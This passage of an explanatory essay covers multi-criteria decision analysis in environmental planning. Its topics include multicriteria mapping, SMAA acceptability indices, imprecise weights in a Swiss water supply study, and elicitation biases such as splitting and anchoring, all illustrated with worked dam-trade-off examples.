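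Recording scores and weights separately helps show why someone changed their mind, which is hard to tell from an ordinary discussion. Suppose a panel learns from a surgeon that a treatment fails more often than they thought. They should lower their scores for that treatment, but the news gives them no reason to care less about, say, fairness between patients. If their weights also move towards the surgeon's, she may have persuaded them with an argument about values, or they may be deferring to her. An analyst can't tell which from the numbers, but can look for the answer in the panel's recorded reasons.

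### Values without a common scale

Supporters of mapping and related methods make three criticisms of multi-attribute utility analysis, and any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong. The most basic is that some values can't be traded against each other on one scale.

Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) distinguish strong from weak comparability in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*. Under strong comparability, a single standard ranks all the options, either with numbers or just from best to worst. Weak comparability involves no such standard, but people can still compare options in particular respects and have good reasons for choosing one. The dam manager could say that Plan Y is better for fish and Plan X for the budget, and deny that either is better overall.

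Analysts can reply that she will have to make a trade-off anyway. If she picks Plan X over Y and Z, the additive model implies that she values the full 10,000 fish at less than about $8.2 million a year. But the critics reject the additive model. Her choice shows that she preferred X on this occasion, but she may not have an exchange rate between fish and money that she would apply to the next river.

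Improving one option slightly can test whether she has such a rate. If she can't choose between X and Y because they are equal in value, another $100,000 a year for X should make her choose X. If she still can't choose, they weren't equal. An analyst could still say that she is merely unsure of her exchange rate, which the test doesn't rule out.

The reply is stronger when an agency makes many similar decisions. If it spends $10 million to prevent a death at one site and refuses to spend $1 million to prevent one at another, it could save more lives with the same money. Even someone who thinks lives and dollars can't be measured on a common scale has reason to object to this pattern of spending.

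People who reject full trade-offs also need another way to choose. *Guide to Multicriteria Evaluation for Environmental Justice Organisations* (Gerber, Rodríguez-Labajos and colleagues, 2013) describes two. One is the lexicographic method, which picks the option that does best on the most important criterion and uses the other criteria only to break ties. If fish came first for the dam manager, she would give up $10 million to save a single fish, which few people would accept.

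The other way is outranking, which compares options in pairs and can treat two options as incomparable. For example, the manager might say that one plan beats another only if it does better on criteria with at least 60 percent of the weight and isn't worse by more than half the scale on any criterion. With her weights of 0.56 and 0.44, none of her three plans beats another. This result reflects how hard the choice is but gives her little help in making it. If she drops the second condition and lowers the threshold to 55 percent, X beats both other plans. The thresholds therefore involve value judgements too, and they are harder to explain than a price for fish.

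Giuseppe Munda's social multi-criteria evaluation uses outranking in public decisions. It involves stakeholders, and its goal is a compromise that balances economic, social and ecological effects. Unlike multicriteria mapping, it is designed to produce a ranking, so people who accept weak comparability can still rank the options.

Multicriteria mapping is open to the same criticism, because it adds up each participant's weighted scores, so good performance on one criterion can make up for bad performance on another. Participants in the GM study could express a matter of principle only outside the scoring and weighting, for instance by ruling an option out. The current manual keeps principles separate from criteria. An analyst using a utility function can do much the same by removing unacceptable options first, as long as someone has asked the stakeholders what they find unacceptable.

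### Who chooses the question

The criticism that best fits the GM dispute is that experts settle much of the answer when they choose the options and criteria. Mayer and Stirling wrote in a 2004 *EMBO reports* article, reposted by GMWatch as *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, that "those who choose the questions determine the answers". A regulator who asks only whether a GM crop is safe enough won't learn whether organic farming would be safer.

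Britain's farm-scale trials, whose first results appeared in 2003, compared fields of GM crops that tolerate weedkiller with fields of ordinary crops. GM rape and beet were significantly worse for wildlife, while GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred crops that also tolerate weedkiller. That would test the effect of genetic modification, whereas the trials tested the effect of changing how farmers control weeds. Both comparisons are scientifically reasonable, but a government that wants to know what will happen in the countryside needs the one used in the trials.

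Analysts reply that stakeholders can frame the problem, and the British Columbia committees did so. The criticism therefore applies fully to Nirex, where specialists framed the problem, but much less to Stave.

Even so, someone has to decide what the exercise is about and whom to invite. Stirling and Mayer chose the six strategies that everyone had to score. The 18 options that participants added broadened the interviews, but an option added by one person can't be compared across all the participants, because the others never scored it. Coburn and colleagues acknowledge that the goal, the core options and the choice of participants all affect each other, and ask researchers to settle them as openly and inclusively as possible. Organisers who do this have less influence over the results, but still a good deal.

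### What one ranking hides

The remaining criticism is that a single ranking conceals uncertainty and dissent. Stirling charted the results of 32 major studies of the risks of modern coal power, all expressed in money per unit of electricity, and needed a logarithmic scale to fit them. Someone who read only one of the studies might not suspect how much its result depended on its assumptions.

Analysts answer that sensitivity analysis can reveal disagreement without giving up the ranking, and often it can. In Phillips's tables for Nirex, for example, an offshore site ranked first under the weights imagined for local people.

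Sensitivity analysis works less well when people disagree about framing. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.5 shows what happens if people care more about an issue already in the model, but not what happens if they care about one the analyst left out. If Stirling and Mayer are right about where their participants differed, varying the weights in one shared model of GM crops would have missed most of the disagreement. It would have missed very little in a case like Sandia, where people agreed on the factors.

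Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Evaluating Animal-Based Foods and Plant-Based Alternatives Using Multi-Criteria and SWOT Analyses* (Blanco-Gutierrez, Varela-Ortega and Manners, 2020) used multicriteria mapping to compare foods and pooled all the stakeholders' views. For each food, its chart has a thick bar between the average low and average high rankings, and a thin line running out to the most extreme ranking anyone gave. The chart shows an overall order and how much people disagreed, but not who disagreed or whether the same people were unhappy about every food.

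### Somebody still has to choose

Multicriteria mapping has spread well beyond GM crops. The University of Sussex lists applications to obesity, geoengineering, antibiotic resistance and, among the latest entries, from 2022, groundwater in sub-Saharan Africa. Version 4.0 of the manual, published in November 2025, covers how to interview people by video call and how to aggregate scores across perspectives. But Coburn and colleagues warn that using the method just to get one final view defeats its purpose, which is to explore how the results change with the point of view, not to prescribe a best choice.

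The drawback is that somebody must still choose, on grounds that the map doesn't supply. Stirling and Mayer's results went to the most senior minister responsible for the issue. A minister with ten charts can reject an option that does badly on all of them, but when the charts conflict, he has to decide whose perspective should count for more. A scaling constant expresses the same interpersonal comparison, but the minister doesn't have to write his down, so he can pick the policy he already wanted and cite whichever chart supports it.

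Supporters of mapping sometimes cite Arrow's theorem to argue that nobody can definitively combine the values of a diverse society. But the theorem doesn't rule out Keeney's approach, in which someone compares one person's gains with another's. People may still have good reasons not to trust an analyst with that comparison.

A map of disagreement can still make some choices harder to defend. Once it was public that only government advisers favoured voluntary controls on GM crops, a minister who kept them would have had to explain why everyone else in the study was wrong. That pressure is useful, but weaker than the pressure from the published weights Edwards wanted for California's coast, where a builder who met the standard could have demanded a permit.

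Many of the GM study's participants, on both sides, also saw value in pursuing several strategies at once, because nobody could be sure which would turn out best. This is easier for a country to do with farming than with nuclear waste disposal. But pollen from GM oilseed rape can reach nearby organic fields, so someone still has to decide how far apart the farms must be and who pays if the distance proves too short.

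## Swiss water supply: deciding with imprecise weights

Participants in multicriteria mapping can give an option a range of scores, but they still have to state exact weights, which many people can't honestly do. The dam manager may be sure that saving $10 million matters more to her than bringing back all 10,000 fish, yet have no idea whether savings should get a weight of 0.55 or 0.65. Analysts can work with incomplete answers like hers, and in a Swiss study of water supply they did so for ten stakeholders.

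### What an incomplete answer can settle

An answer such as "savings matter at least as much as fish" or "the weight on savings is between 0.4 and 0.6" narrows the weights to an admissible set. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, lists the usual forms of such answers, including limits on a weight, limits on the ratio between two weights, and a full or partial ranking of the weights. The analyst then looks for an option that ranks first at every admissible weight. If there is none, the analyst can still discard any option that another option beats at every admissible weight.

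At the dam, "at least as much" means that w, the weight on savings, is 0.5 or more. Plan Y then scores at most 0.5, while Plan Z scores 0.55 at any weight, so the manager can discard Y. Plan X beats Z only if w is above 0.55, so the analyst now only needs to ask her whether all the fish are worth more than about $8.2 million a year.

The check is just as simple with many attributes. Under the additive model, option a's lead over option b is

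Σ wⱼ (vⱼ(a) − vⱼ(b))

which changes in a straight line as the weights change. Limits of the kinds above give the admissible set flat sides and sharp corners, so if a leads b at every corner, it also leads everywhere inside.

Often no plan can be ruled out. If w is between 0.4 and 0.6, each of the three plans ranks first at some admissible weight. An analyst can still measure what share of the admissible weights favours each plan.

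### Helsinki harbour

Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen developed a way to do this while helping to plan Helsinki's cargo harbour. The environmental assessment, which began in 1994, compared 25 combinations of shipping channels, railways and roads. The three designed the method for cases where analysts can't use the decision makers' preferences (Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen, 1999, *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development*).

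In *Using Multicriteria Methods in Environmental Planning and Management*, Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen give several reasons why this happens. A Finnish municipal council can have about 100 members, most of whom have other full-time jobs. Some don't want to commit early in a long process, and others are afraid to state their preferences publicly because they will later need votes from both sides. Averaging the weights of those who do answer can also select an option that nobody would have chosen, as with the finance and fishing groups at the dam.

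The three researchers reversed the usual question and asked which weights would make each option the best. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, describe three results that an analyst can report. (SMAA originally stood for stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, and "multicriteria" later replaced "multiobjective".)

The first result is the acceptability index, the share of admissible weights under which an option takes a given rank. For option i and rank r it is

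bᵢʳ = ∫ f(s) [ ∫ g(w) dw ] ds

Here s is a possible set of scores for all the options, f(s) is its probability density, and g(w) is a distribution over the admissible weights. The inner integral covers only the weights that put option i in rank r when the scores are s.

If the dam plans' scores are certain and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the indices are:

| Plan | First | Second | Third |
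|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Y | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Z | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The original method used only the first column, which makes Z look poor. Lahdelma and Salminen added the other ranks in *SMAA-2* (2001), because an extreme option can come first under many weights and still lack majority support. Z never comes last, so it may be a good compromise.

The second result is the central weight vector, the average of the weights that put an option first:

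wᵢᶜ = (1/bᵢ¹) ∫ f(s) [ ∫ g(w) w dw ] ds

The inner integral now covers the weights that rank option i first. The central weight on savings is 0.775 for X, 0.225 for Y and 0.5 for Z. A council member can compare these figures with her own views without disclosing them.

The third is the confidence factor, the probability that an option ranks first at its own central weights, given the uncertainty in the scores:

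pᵢᶜ = ∫ f(s) ds, taken over the scores for which option i is best at wᵢᶜ

Suppose Plan Z's score on fish is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.65. With a score of 0.45, Z can at best tie for first, but with 0.65 it ranks first when w is between 0.39 and 0.59. Its acceptability index is still about 10 percent and its central weight is 0.49, but its confidence factor is only 50 percent because Y beats it at that weight if the score is 0.45. A better forecast of Z's effect on fish would then help more than further questions about values.

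With many attributes, a computer estimates the integrals by drawing weights at random. If there are n attributes and no limits on the weights, it draws n − 1 numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and uses the gaps between neighbouring numbers, including the end points 0 and 1, as the weights. Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, however many attributes there are.

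Helsinki used the extended method in a 1997 competition to clean polluted soil before building homes. According to *Multicriteria decision support in a technology competition for cleaning polluted soil*, the method helped a board of eight experts choose three finalists from nine proposals.

### Ten stakeholders near Zurich

Scholten, Maurer and Lienert (2017), in *Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment to support long-term water supply*, did ask people for their weights, but accepted imprecise answers. They studied four small municipalities near Zurich, where five utilities supply about 24,200 people. Some utilities replaced a pipe only after it failed.

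The researchers identified 29 stakeholders and chose ten, mainly for their influence and for how much water planning affected them. They worked with the stakeholders to build a hierarchy of 44 objectives under five headings: fairness between generations, protection of groundwater and other resources, good water supply, social acceptance and low costs. They measured the objectives with 30 attributes.

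Each of the ten people gave 44 weight intervals, using swing weighting at every branch of the hierarchy. The interviewers elicited detailed value curves for only the one to four attributes, out of 30, that each person had rated most important in an earlier survey. For some of the others, they asked roughly how the curve bent. Where they had no information, they allowed a wide range of shapes.

For each stakeholder, the computer then drew 1,000 combinations of weights, curves and a further number, α, in the formula

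V = α Σ wⱼvⱼ + (1 − α) Π vⱼ^wⱼ

When α is 1, this is the additive model. When α is 0, an option that scores 0 on any attribute with a positive weight scores 0 overall. The researchers wanted to allow for this because low costs can't fully make up for unsafe drinking water. They hadn't asked anyone about α, so they drew it from the whole range between 0 and 1. They also drew the options' performance at random to reflect the uncertainty in the forecasts for 2050.

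Some stakeholders had set minimum levels, below which they would reject an option whatever its other merits. If these levels had been applied as stated, every option but one would have been unacceptable to at least one stakeholder. Even the present system would have failed on hygiene, although none of the ten had complained about it. Swiss law allows no faecal bacteria in samples, but most of these utilities take only one to four samples a year, and an expert judged that contamination was possible on up to five days a year.

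The researchers relaxed the minimum levels so that the present system passed. This was reasonable, since the stakeholders were evidently content to drink the water, but it meant changing their stated values after the interviews. The researchers recommend forecasting the options' performance before people set minimum levels, so that they can see what each level would rule out.

Of the 13 options, three did consistently well:

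- **Joint cooperative.** One cooperative runs all the services and maintains the pipes before they fail. It uses narrower pipes, local tanks for firefighting and rainwater for toilets, and can import as much treated lake water as it needs.
- **Public agency.** An agency shared by the municipalities runs a centralised system like today's, with better treatment and extensive maintenance.
- **Agency with rain tanks.** The same kind of agency does a moderate amount of maintenance and stores rainwater for firefighting.

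The table shows which options came out best for each stakeholder with the relaxed minimum levels.

| Stakeholder | If the population grows strongly | If present trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal engineer, operating staff, municipal finance, engineering consultant, regional water cooperative, cantonal environment agency, cantonal water laboratory | Joint cooperative | Joint cooperative |
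| Local water cooperative | Joint cooperative | Joint cooperative or public agency |
| Gas and water industry association | Public agency | Joint cooperative or public agency |
| National environment agency | Agency with rain tanks, joint cooperative, or a combined water and wastewater service | Joint cooperative or public agency |

All three leading options beat the present system for every stakeholder in both futures, but "beat" has a weaker meaning here than in the dam case. Scholten and colleagues compared the spread of each option's scores and counted one option as beating another if it was more likely to exceed any given score, even if it scored lower at some admissible weights. If w can be anywhere between 0 and 1, for example, Plans X and Y have the same spread of scores. Adding 0.01 to X's score would make it beat Y by this test, although Y would still score higher at nearly half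 the weights.

The stakeholders' weights differed considerably, but their rankings were similar because they all cared about things that regular pipe renewal improves. Most gave costs a low weight, possibly because none of the ten represented only the households that would pay the bills. However, related research on wastewater found that the general public also gave costs little weight.

The researchers had also improved the joint cooperative option by removing its limit on imports of lake water. The earlier version, which limited imports to 10 percent, did well if present trends continued but overused the groundwater if the population grew. Without the limit, the option did well in both futures, though it cost slightly more and made the region less self-sufficient.

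The elicited weights made little difference to which options came out ahead. A simple model with equal weights and no stakeholder preferences ranked the same three options above the present system, along with the earlier version of the joint cooperative. Scholten and colleagues prefer the models with preferences, partly because these separate the best and worst options more clearly. Clearer separation is weak evidence of accuracy, because a formula that penalises unbalanced options tends to widen the gap whether or not stakeholders would want the penalty. The study was a research project and didn't support a live decision, so nobody had to give anything up to reach agreement.

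### The distribution is a value judgement

Equal weights are not necessarily neutral, because there is more than one way to make the Swiss weights equal. If all 30 attributes get the same weight, good water supply gets 60 percent of the total weight because it has 18 attributes, and costs get less than 7 percent because they have two. If the five headings get equal weights, water supply and costs get 20 percent each.

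Drawing weights at random has the same problem, because each attribute gets an equal weight on average. Tervonen describes a study of lifts for a tall office building in which four of the six attributes measured passengers' waiting and journey times. With no limits on the weights, these four would have averaged two-thirds of the total weight. He and his co-authors lowered that average to 53 percent by giving cost and floor area a minimum weight of 0.1 each. This balance may be sensible, but it rests on a judgement about how much passengers' time should count.

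The dam example shows how much such choices can matter. In each row of the table, the only assumption about the manager's values is that every number in some range is equally likely.

| Assumption | X first | Y first | Z first |
|---|---|---|---|
| w is between 0 and 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| w and the Swiss α are both between 0 and 1 | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| All the fish are worth between $0 and $40 million a year | 20% | 69% | 10% |
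| w is between 0 and 1, but the range of savings is now $100 million | 8% | 89% | 3% |

In the second row, Z gains because it has no zero scores. In the third row, the analyst treats dollar values, rather than weights, as equally likely, which makes high values for the fish more common. In the last row, only the scale has changed. Tervonen warns that adding one option to the list can have the same effect.

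An acceptability index also doesn't measure how many stakeholders support an option. If ten stakeholders each had a w of 0.5, all of them would choose Z, even though its index in the first row is only 10 percent. Lahdelma and colleagues say the method can find compromises acceptable to many stakeholders. It can suggest possible compromises, but finding out how many stakeholders would accept one requires knowing their own values.

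Limits that everyone accepts make the index more informative. If all the stakeholders agree that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, X and Y each come first in 25 percent of cases and Z in 50 percent. Z's lead now depends partly on the limits they agreed on, but it still depends on treating all the weights in that range as equally likely. If everyone's w turned out to be 0.6, they would all choose X.

When people's limits don't overlap, the analyst has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the finance group puts w between 0.7 and 0.9, and the fishing group puts it between 0.1 and 0.3. If the analyst pools the two ranges, X and Y each come first half the time and Z never does. If the analyst admits everything from 0.1 to 0.9, Z comes first 12.5 percent of the time, but only at weights that neither group accepts. Scholten and colleagues avoided this choice by analysing each person's intervals separately.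 They also averaged the scores across the ten people, which in effect gives everyone the same scaling constant, but the case for the three leading options doesn't depend on that average.

### Limits without a distribution

An analyst can avoid choosing a distribution by using only the limits. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, did this for an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning and threatens Sweden's native crayfish. People found it in Sweden in November 2012 and immediately removed twelve. By the following spring, after a very cold winter, nobody knew whether any were left.

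The researchers allowed the chance that some remained to be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Experts put the chance that trial fishing would detect them between 10 and 50 percent, and the fishing found none. If t is the chance beforehand that crayfish are present and d is the chance of detecting them, the chance that they are there after an unsuccessful search is

t(1 − d) / (1 − td)

Within the limits, this can be anything from about 5 to 89 percent, so any single figure would have been hard to defend.

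Sahlin and her co-authors compared six options on harm to other living things, how long the effects would last, feasibility and cost. A crayfish specialist with more than 30 years' experience scored the options and weighted the criteria using a version of swing weighting that allows imprecise answers. Draining the water was consistently a bad choice when combined with dredging and sieving, with a biocide or with raising the pH, even though the experts thought the biocide was certain to kill the crayfish.

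That left three options: doing nothing, fishing for the crayfish, or draining the water and removing them by hand. The managers did nothing, and by the time of the paper nobody had reported another of these crayfish in Sweden. This good outcome doesn't test the analysis, because the winter may already have killed the crayfish. A bigger weakness is that one expert provided the utility limits, although the managers faced competing interests. The limits reflect his own uncertainty, and other stakeholders' values may have fallen outside them.

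Limits alone may not rank the remaining options, so the decision maker may need another rule, which could be to choose the option that can never fall far behind the best. If w is between 0.4 and 0.6, Plan Z is never more than 0.05 behind the best plan, while X and Y can each be 0.2 behind. A manager who is unsure of her own weight therefore has a good reason to choose Z. If 0.4 is the angler's weight and 0.6 is the finance official's, the rule also assumes that a loss of 0.05 matters equally to both.

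## How far weights depend on the way they are elicited

A dam manager who gives a range of weights may not have a real weight, although analysts usually assume that she has one somewhere within the range. People rarely have to trade money against river fish, and when asked to, they often form a preference while answering, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). The weights they give therefore depend partly on how the question is asked.

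Slovic describes three views of what values are. In the first, values are like body temperature: they exist whether or not anyone measures them, and people report them with some error. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people construct their values when someone asks. Slovic thinks the third view fits the experiments best, at least for complex and unfamiliar choices. He draws on work by John Payne and colleagues, who describe how people adapt their shortcuts to the task. People may start from a convenient number and adjust it, or rely on the attribute that seems most important.

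Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that people care strongly about air, water and wildlife but doubt that they hold these values as dollar amounts. Most shoppers can price groceries, fewer can price a house, and almost nobody has experience of paying for an endangered species.

In one study, people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, which implies a value of $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, which implies $8,900. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 across the 34 causes, so they agreed closely about which deaths were worse, but their implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100.

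### Clean air or a better computer

Two ways of eliciting the same preference should rank the options in the same order. When they don't, psychologists call the result a preference reversal. Julie Irwin, Slovic and two colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and a computer upgrade, and to say how much money each improvement was worth to them. Forty-one percent of respondents chose the cleaner air but put a higher monetary value on the computer upgrade.

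Random mistakes would produce some reversals, but the researchers had predicted the direction of the ones they found. Slovic explains that people look for reasons when they choose, and they can find nobler reasons for choosing clean air than for choosing a computer. A question about money makes them think of prices, and clean air, unlike a computer, has no price.

Preferences between saving lives and saving money can reverse in the same way. In another experiment, 67 percent of people chose a road safety programme that would save more lives over one with a lower cost per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. An analyst who infers weights from choices may therefore put more weight on lives than one who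 asks people to fill in the missing figure.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the early experiments on reversals, which used gambles. They tested 13 criticisms and possible explanations, including the possibility that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But a resident who answers questions about a river gets one attempt and no penalty, and may wait years to see the result.

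### What changes the weights

Dividing an objective into two should not change its total weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people hierarchies with three objectives, specified with three, four, five or six attributes. People put significantly more weight on the parts specified in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived weights from judgements of whole options. In later experiments, it appeared even when researchers told people to avoid it.

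Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer an explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They suggest that people start by giving every attribute in a group the same weight and then adjust too little. A simple version of this idea is

stated weightⱼ = λ/n + (1 − λ)wⱼ

where n is the number of attributes, wⱼ is the weight the person would reach by adjusting fully, and λ is how strongly the equal starting point still pulls.

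Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that the dam manager's fully adjusted weights are 0.56 for savings and 0.44 for fish. With two attributes, she states a weight of about 0.53 for savings, and Plan Z wins. If the analyst splits fish into salmon and trout, and each plan scores the same on both as it did on fish, she states about 0.44 for savings, and Plan Y wins. An analyst who knew λ could calculate the fully adjusted weights from her stated ones, and Jacobi and Hobbs built their model partly for such corrections. But the formula would also produce weights for someone who had no settled weights to begin with.

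People also adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found this with both methods they tested. The error was smaller with a regression procedure than when people stated the ratios between weights directly.

If the range of savings at the dam doubles to $20 million, the manager should raise her points for savings from 100 to 200 and keep fish at 80. If she raises them only to 150, her weights imply that all the fish are worth $10.7 million a year instead of $8 million. Plan X then falls from first place to last, and Plan Z comes first. Showing people the ranges explicitly reduces this error, and so does training.

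*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reports conflicting experimental results on how much the weighting method matters. In one experiment, trade-off questions gave the most important objective more weight than swing weighting or direct rating did. Another found no difference between the three methods.

The analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare objectives two at a time, tends to spread the weights further apart. But its usual scale runs only from 1 to 9, so with ten objectives no weight can exceed 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5, even for someone who cares almost entirely about one objective.

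### Asking again later

These experiments varied the question but didn't repeat the same one weeks or months later, so they don't show whether people would give the same weights again. In Gardiner and Edwards's coastal study, each group's average ratings stayed similar when people rated the same permits again. But individual changes can cancel out in an average, and people were rating whole permits, which is easier than weighting attributes.

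A better test would ask the same people for their weights twice, some months apart, and compare each person's answers. Everyone could get swing questions the first time, and half could get a different method the second time. If only the people who got the same method twice gave the same weights, the weights would be stable over time but would depend on the method. However, people might repeat their weights only because they remembered them, or change them because they had learned something about the river.

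How stable the weights need to be depends on the options. At the dam, a small change in the manager's points for fish could only swap the ranks of Plans X and Z, which are nearly tied, but a rise from 80 to more than about 122 would make Plan Y the best.

People may not notice that their own values are likely to change. Gülüm, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) call this projection bias and list it among six time-related biases in *Intertemporal Judgements in Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*. It matters in decisions about dams and waste sites because people will live with the results for decades. The paper's suggestions for reducing these biases still need testing.

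### Sixty-one real applications

Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions with few objectives. Marttunen and colleagues therefore looked for the same patterns in 61 published environmental and energy applications from 25 countries. These contained 230 weight profiles, each either one person's weights or a group's average weights.

| Question | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
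| Do objectives in the smallest branch get more weight each than those in the largest? | 23 cases, 103 profiles | Yes, in 71% of profiles |
| Do environmental objectives get more weight than economic ones? | 31 cases, 124 profiles | Yes, in 77%; the means were 0.38 and 0.22 |
| Do social objectives get more weight than economic ones? | 25 cases, 96 profiles | Yes, in 71%; the means were 0.29 and 0.21 |
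| Do people give the main objectives nearly equal weights? | 10 cases, 96 profiles | Only in 5% |

Marttunen and colleagues call the first result asymmetry bias. In nearly all the cases whose procedure they could identify, people weighted the main headings first and then the objectives under each heading. Suppose one heading has two objectives, another has five, and all seven matter equally. The second heading should get 2.5 times as much weight as the first. If someone gives both headings a weight of 0.5, each objective under the first gets 0.25 and each under the second gets 0.10. In about a third of the profiles, the headings with the most and the fewest objectives had roughly equal total weights.

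The evidence for this bias is at most suggestive. A heading may have five objectives because it is complicated to measure, and if it matters no more than the other heading, a weight of 0.10 for each objective is correct. The published weights are not enough to tell which explanation applies.

A second test has a similar problem. In 20 profiles, the objective with the highest weight was under a heading that didn't have the highest weight. In 17 of these (85 percent), that heading had the fewest objectives. This is largely a result of arithmetic, because an objective under a lower-weighted heading can come first most easily when it shares the heading's weight with few others. The paper's summary table gives the 85 percent as if it applied to all 65 profiles in the analysis, but the correct figure for all 65 is 65 percent.

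The tests also treat profiles from the same case as independent, although one analyst may have influenced them all. Fourteen of the cases were Finnish or Swiss studies that the researchers already knew, so the sample was not random.

They found no equalising bias, the tendency to give everything the same weight. The lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. This is good evidence that people don't divide the weight equally, but it doesn't rule out the weaker bias towards equal weights that Jacobi and Hobbs describe. Someone with settled weights of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.07 and a λ of 0.3 would state about 0.43, 0.42 and 0.15, which are far from equal but closer together than the settled weights.

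Marttunen and colleagues couldn't test for splitting or range effects. Such tests require giving different versions of the same hierarchy, or different ranges, to the same people or to comparable groups, but published applications usually contain only one version.

### Why practice may differ from the laboratory

Stakeholders who have been in a dispute over a river for years probably have firmer views than students given an invented decision, which may explain why equal weights are rare in practice. An analyst may also question the stakeholders' answers and let them revise them. Some students, by contrast, treated an experiment on splitting attributes as a calculation exercise.

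Having many objectives could also make the biases worse. The 61 hierarchies had about 15 lowest-level objectives on average, and one had 51. In each of the ten cases with more than 20 objectives, over two-thirds of the objectives had weights of 0.05 or less. Several minor concerns can then together outweigh the one that matters most.

Marttunen, Haag and colleagues explain in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that hierarchies grow partly because stakeholders know their own fields in detail and analysts don't want to leave out anyone's concern. Merging objectives is risky too, because the merged objective may get less weight than its parts would have received separately.

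The higher weights for the environment are not necessarily a bias. Many of the stakeholders worked for organisations with an environmental or social mission, and few would have had to pay for the projects. In some cases, the options may have differed little in cost, which would justify a low weight on cost. But one stakeholder in a wind farm study gave seven times as much weight to a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, as to a difference of €117 million in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant this, but the weighting method didn't require anyone to think about those amounts.

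### Building a preference

One response is to accept that elicitation creates preferences and try to do it well. Gregory and colleagues took this approach when they criticised contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement. They wanted survey designers to work as "architects" of values instead of "archaeologists" who uncover them. They recommended multi-attribute methods because people find it hard to consider every aspect of a river or forest when naming a single price.

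Asking about one attribute at a time helps people consider more of them, but experiments on weights show that it also lets the analyst's list of attributes influence the weights. In Weber's experiment, weights derived from judgements of whole options were less sensitive to splitting attributes. This is a good reason to ask for both kinds of judgement and discuss any conflict between them.

Marttunen and colleagues recommend training people about the biases and asking questions to check that their answers are consistent. They also suggest simplifying hierarchies with more than about 15 objectives and directly comparing objectives from different branches. In some studies, analysts asked for weights on the main objectives before showing people the detailed ones, so that people wouldn't give a main objective more weight because it had a longer list under it.

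This gives the analyst a good deal of influence. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a similar worry about patients choosing treatment with their doctors. If the doctor's explanation helps create the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim merely to respect it, and has to help without dominating. An analyst who works for the dam's owner is in an even more awkward position, because the owner has an interest in the answer.

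### Recent tests of debiasing

An analyst can also try to cancel a bias by asking for the same comparison from opposite directions. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested this with 336 people and an imaginary choice between apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), distance to work (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres).

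Suppose that rent matters most to someone and distance to the shops matters least. The analyst first uses rent as the measure and asks what fall in rent from €1,500 would be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km. Her settled answer would be €500, but she starts from no reduction and stops at €400, which makes the commute look less important relative to rent than it is. The analyst then asks what cut in the commute would be worth as much as having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500. Her settled answer would be 4 km, but she stops at 3.2 km. Because a smaller cut seems to match the better location, the commute looks more important relative to the shops than it is.

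With straight-line value functions, and a better location for the shops worth €200 a month, the weights are:

| Method | Rent | Commute | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled values | 56.3% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Rent as the measure | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Shops as the measure | 52.2% | 36.2% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 57.1% | 31.3% | 11.6% |

The combined method finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. In this example, it nearly removes the errors in the first two weights. It doesn't help with the third, because with three attributes the method always gives the least important one the same weight it gets when it serves as the measure.

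Sun and colleagues report that anchoring significantly affected the weights and that combining the two directions reduced this effect. They calculated the combined weights from the same answers, so the method itself partly accounts for a result between the two extremes. They also skipped the step in which people normally review their inconsistencies. Because nobody knew the participants' true weights, they measured bias as disagreement between procedures, which does not show that the combined weights were more accurate, only that they were more balanced.

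In 2025, Sun and co-authors found that the analyst's starting point affected people's answers to midpoint questions. Giving people an opposing starting point, or none, reduced the effect. In 2024, Rezaei and co-authors found that comparing attributes with both the most and the least important one led to less anchoring than SMART and swing weighting did.

### Is there anything to measure?

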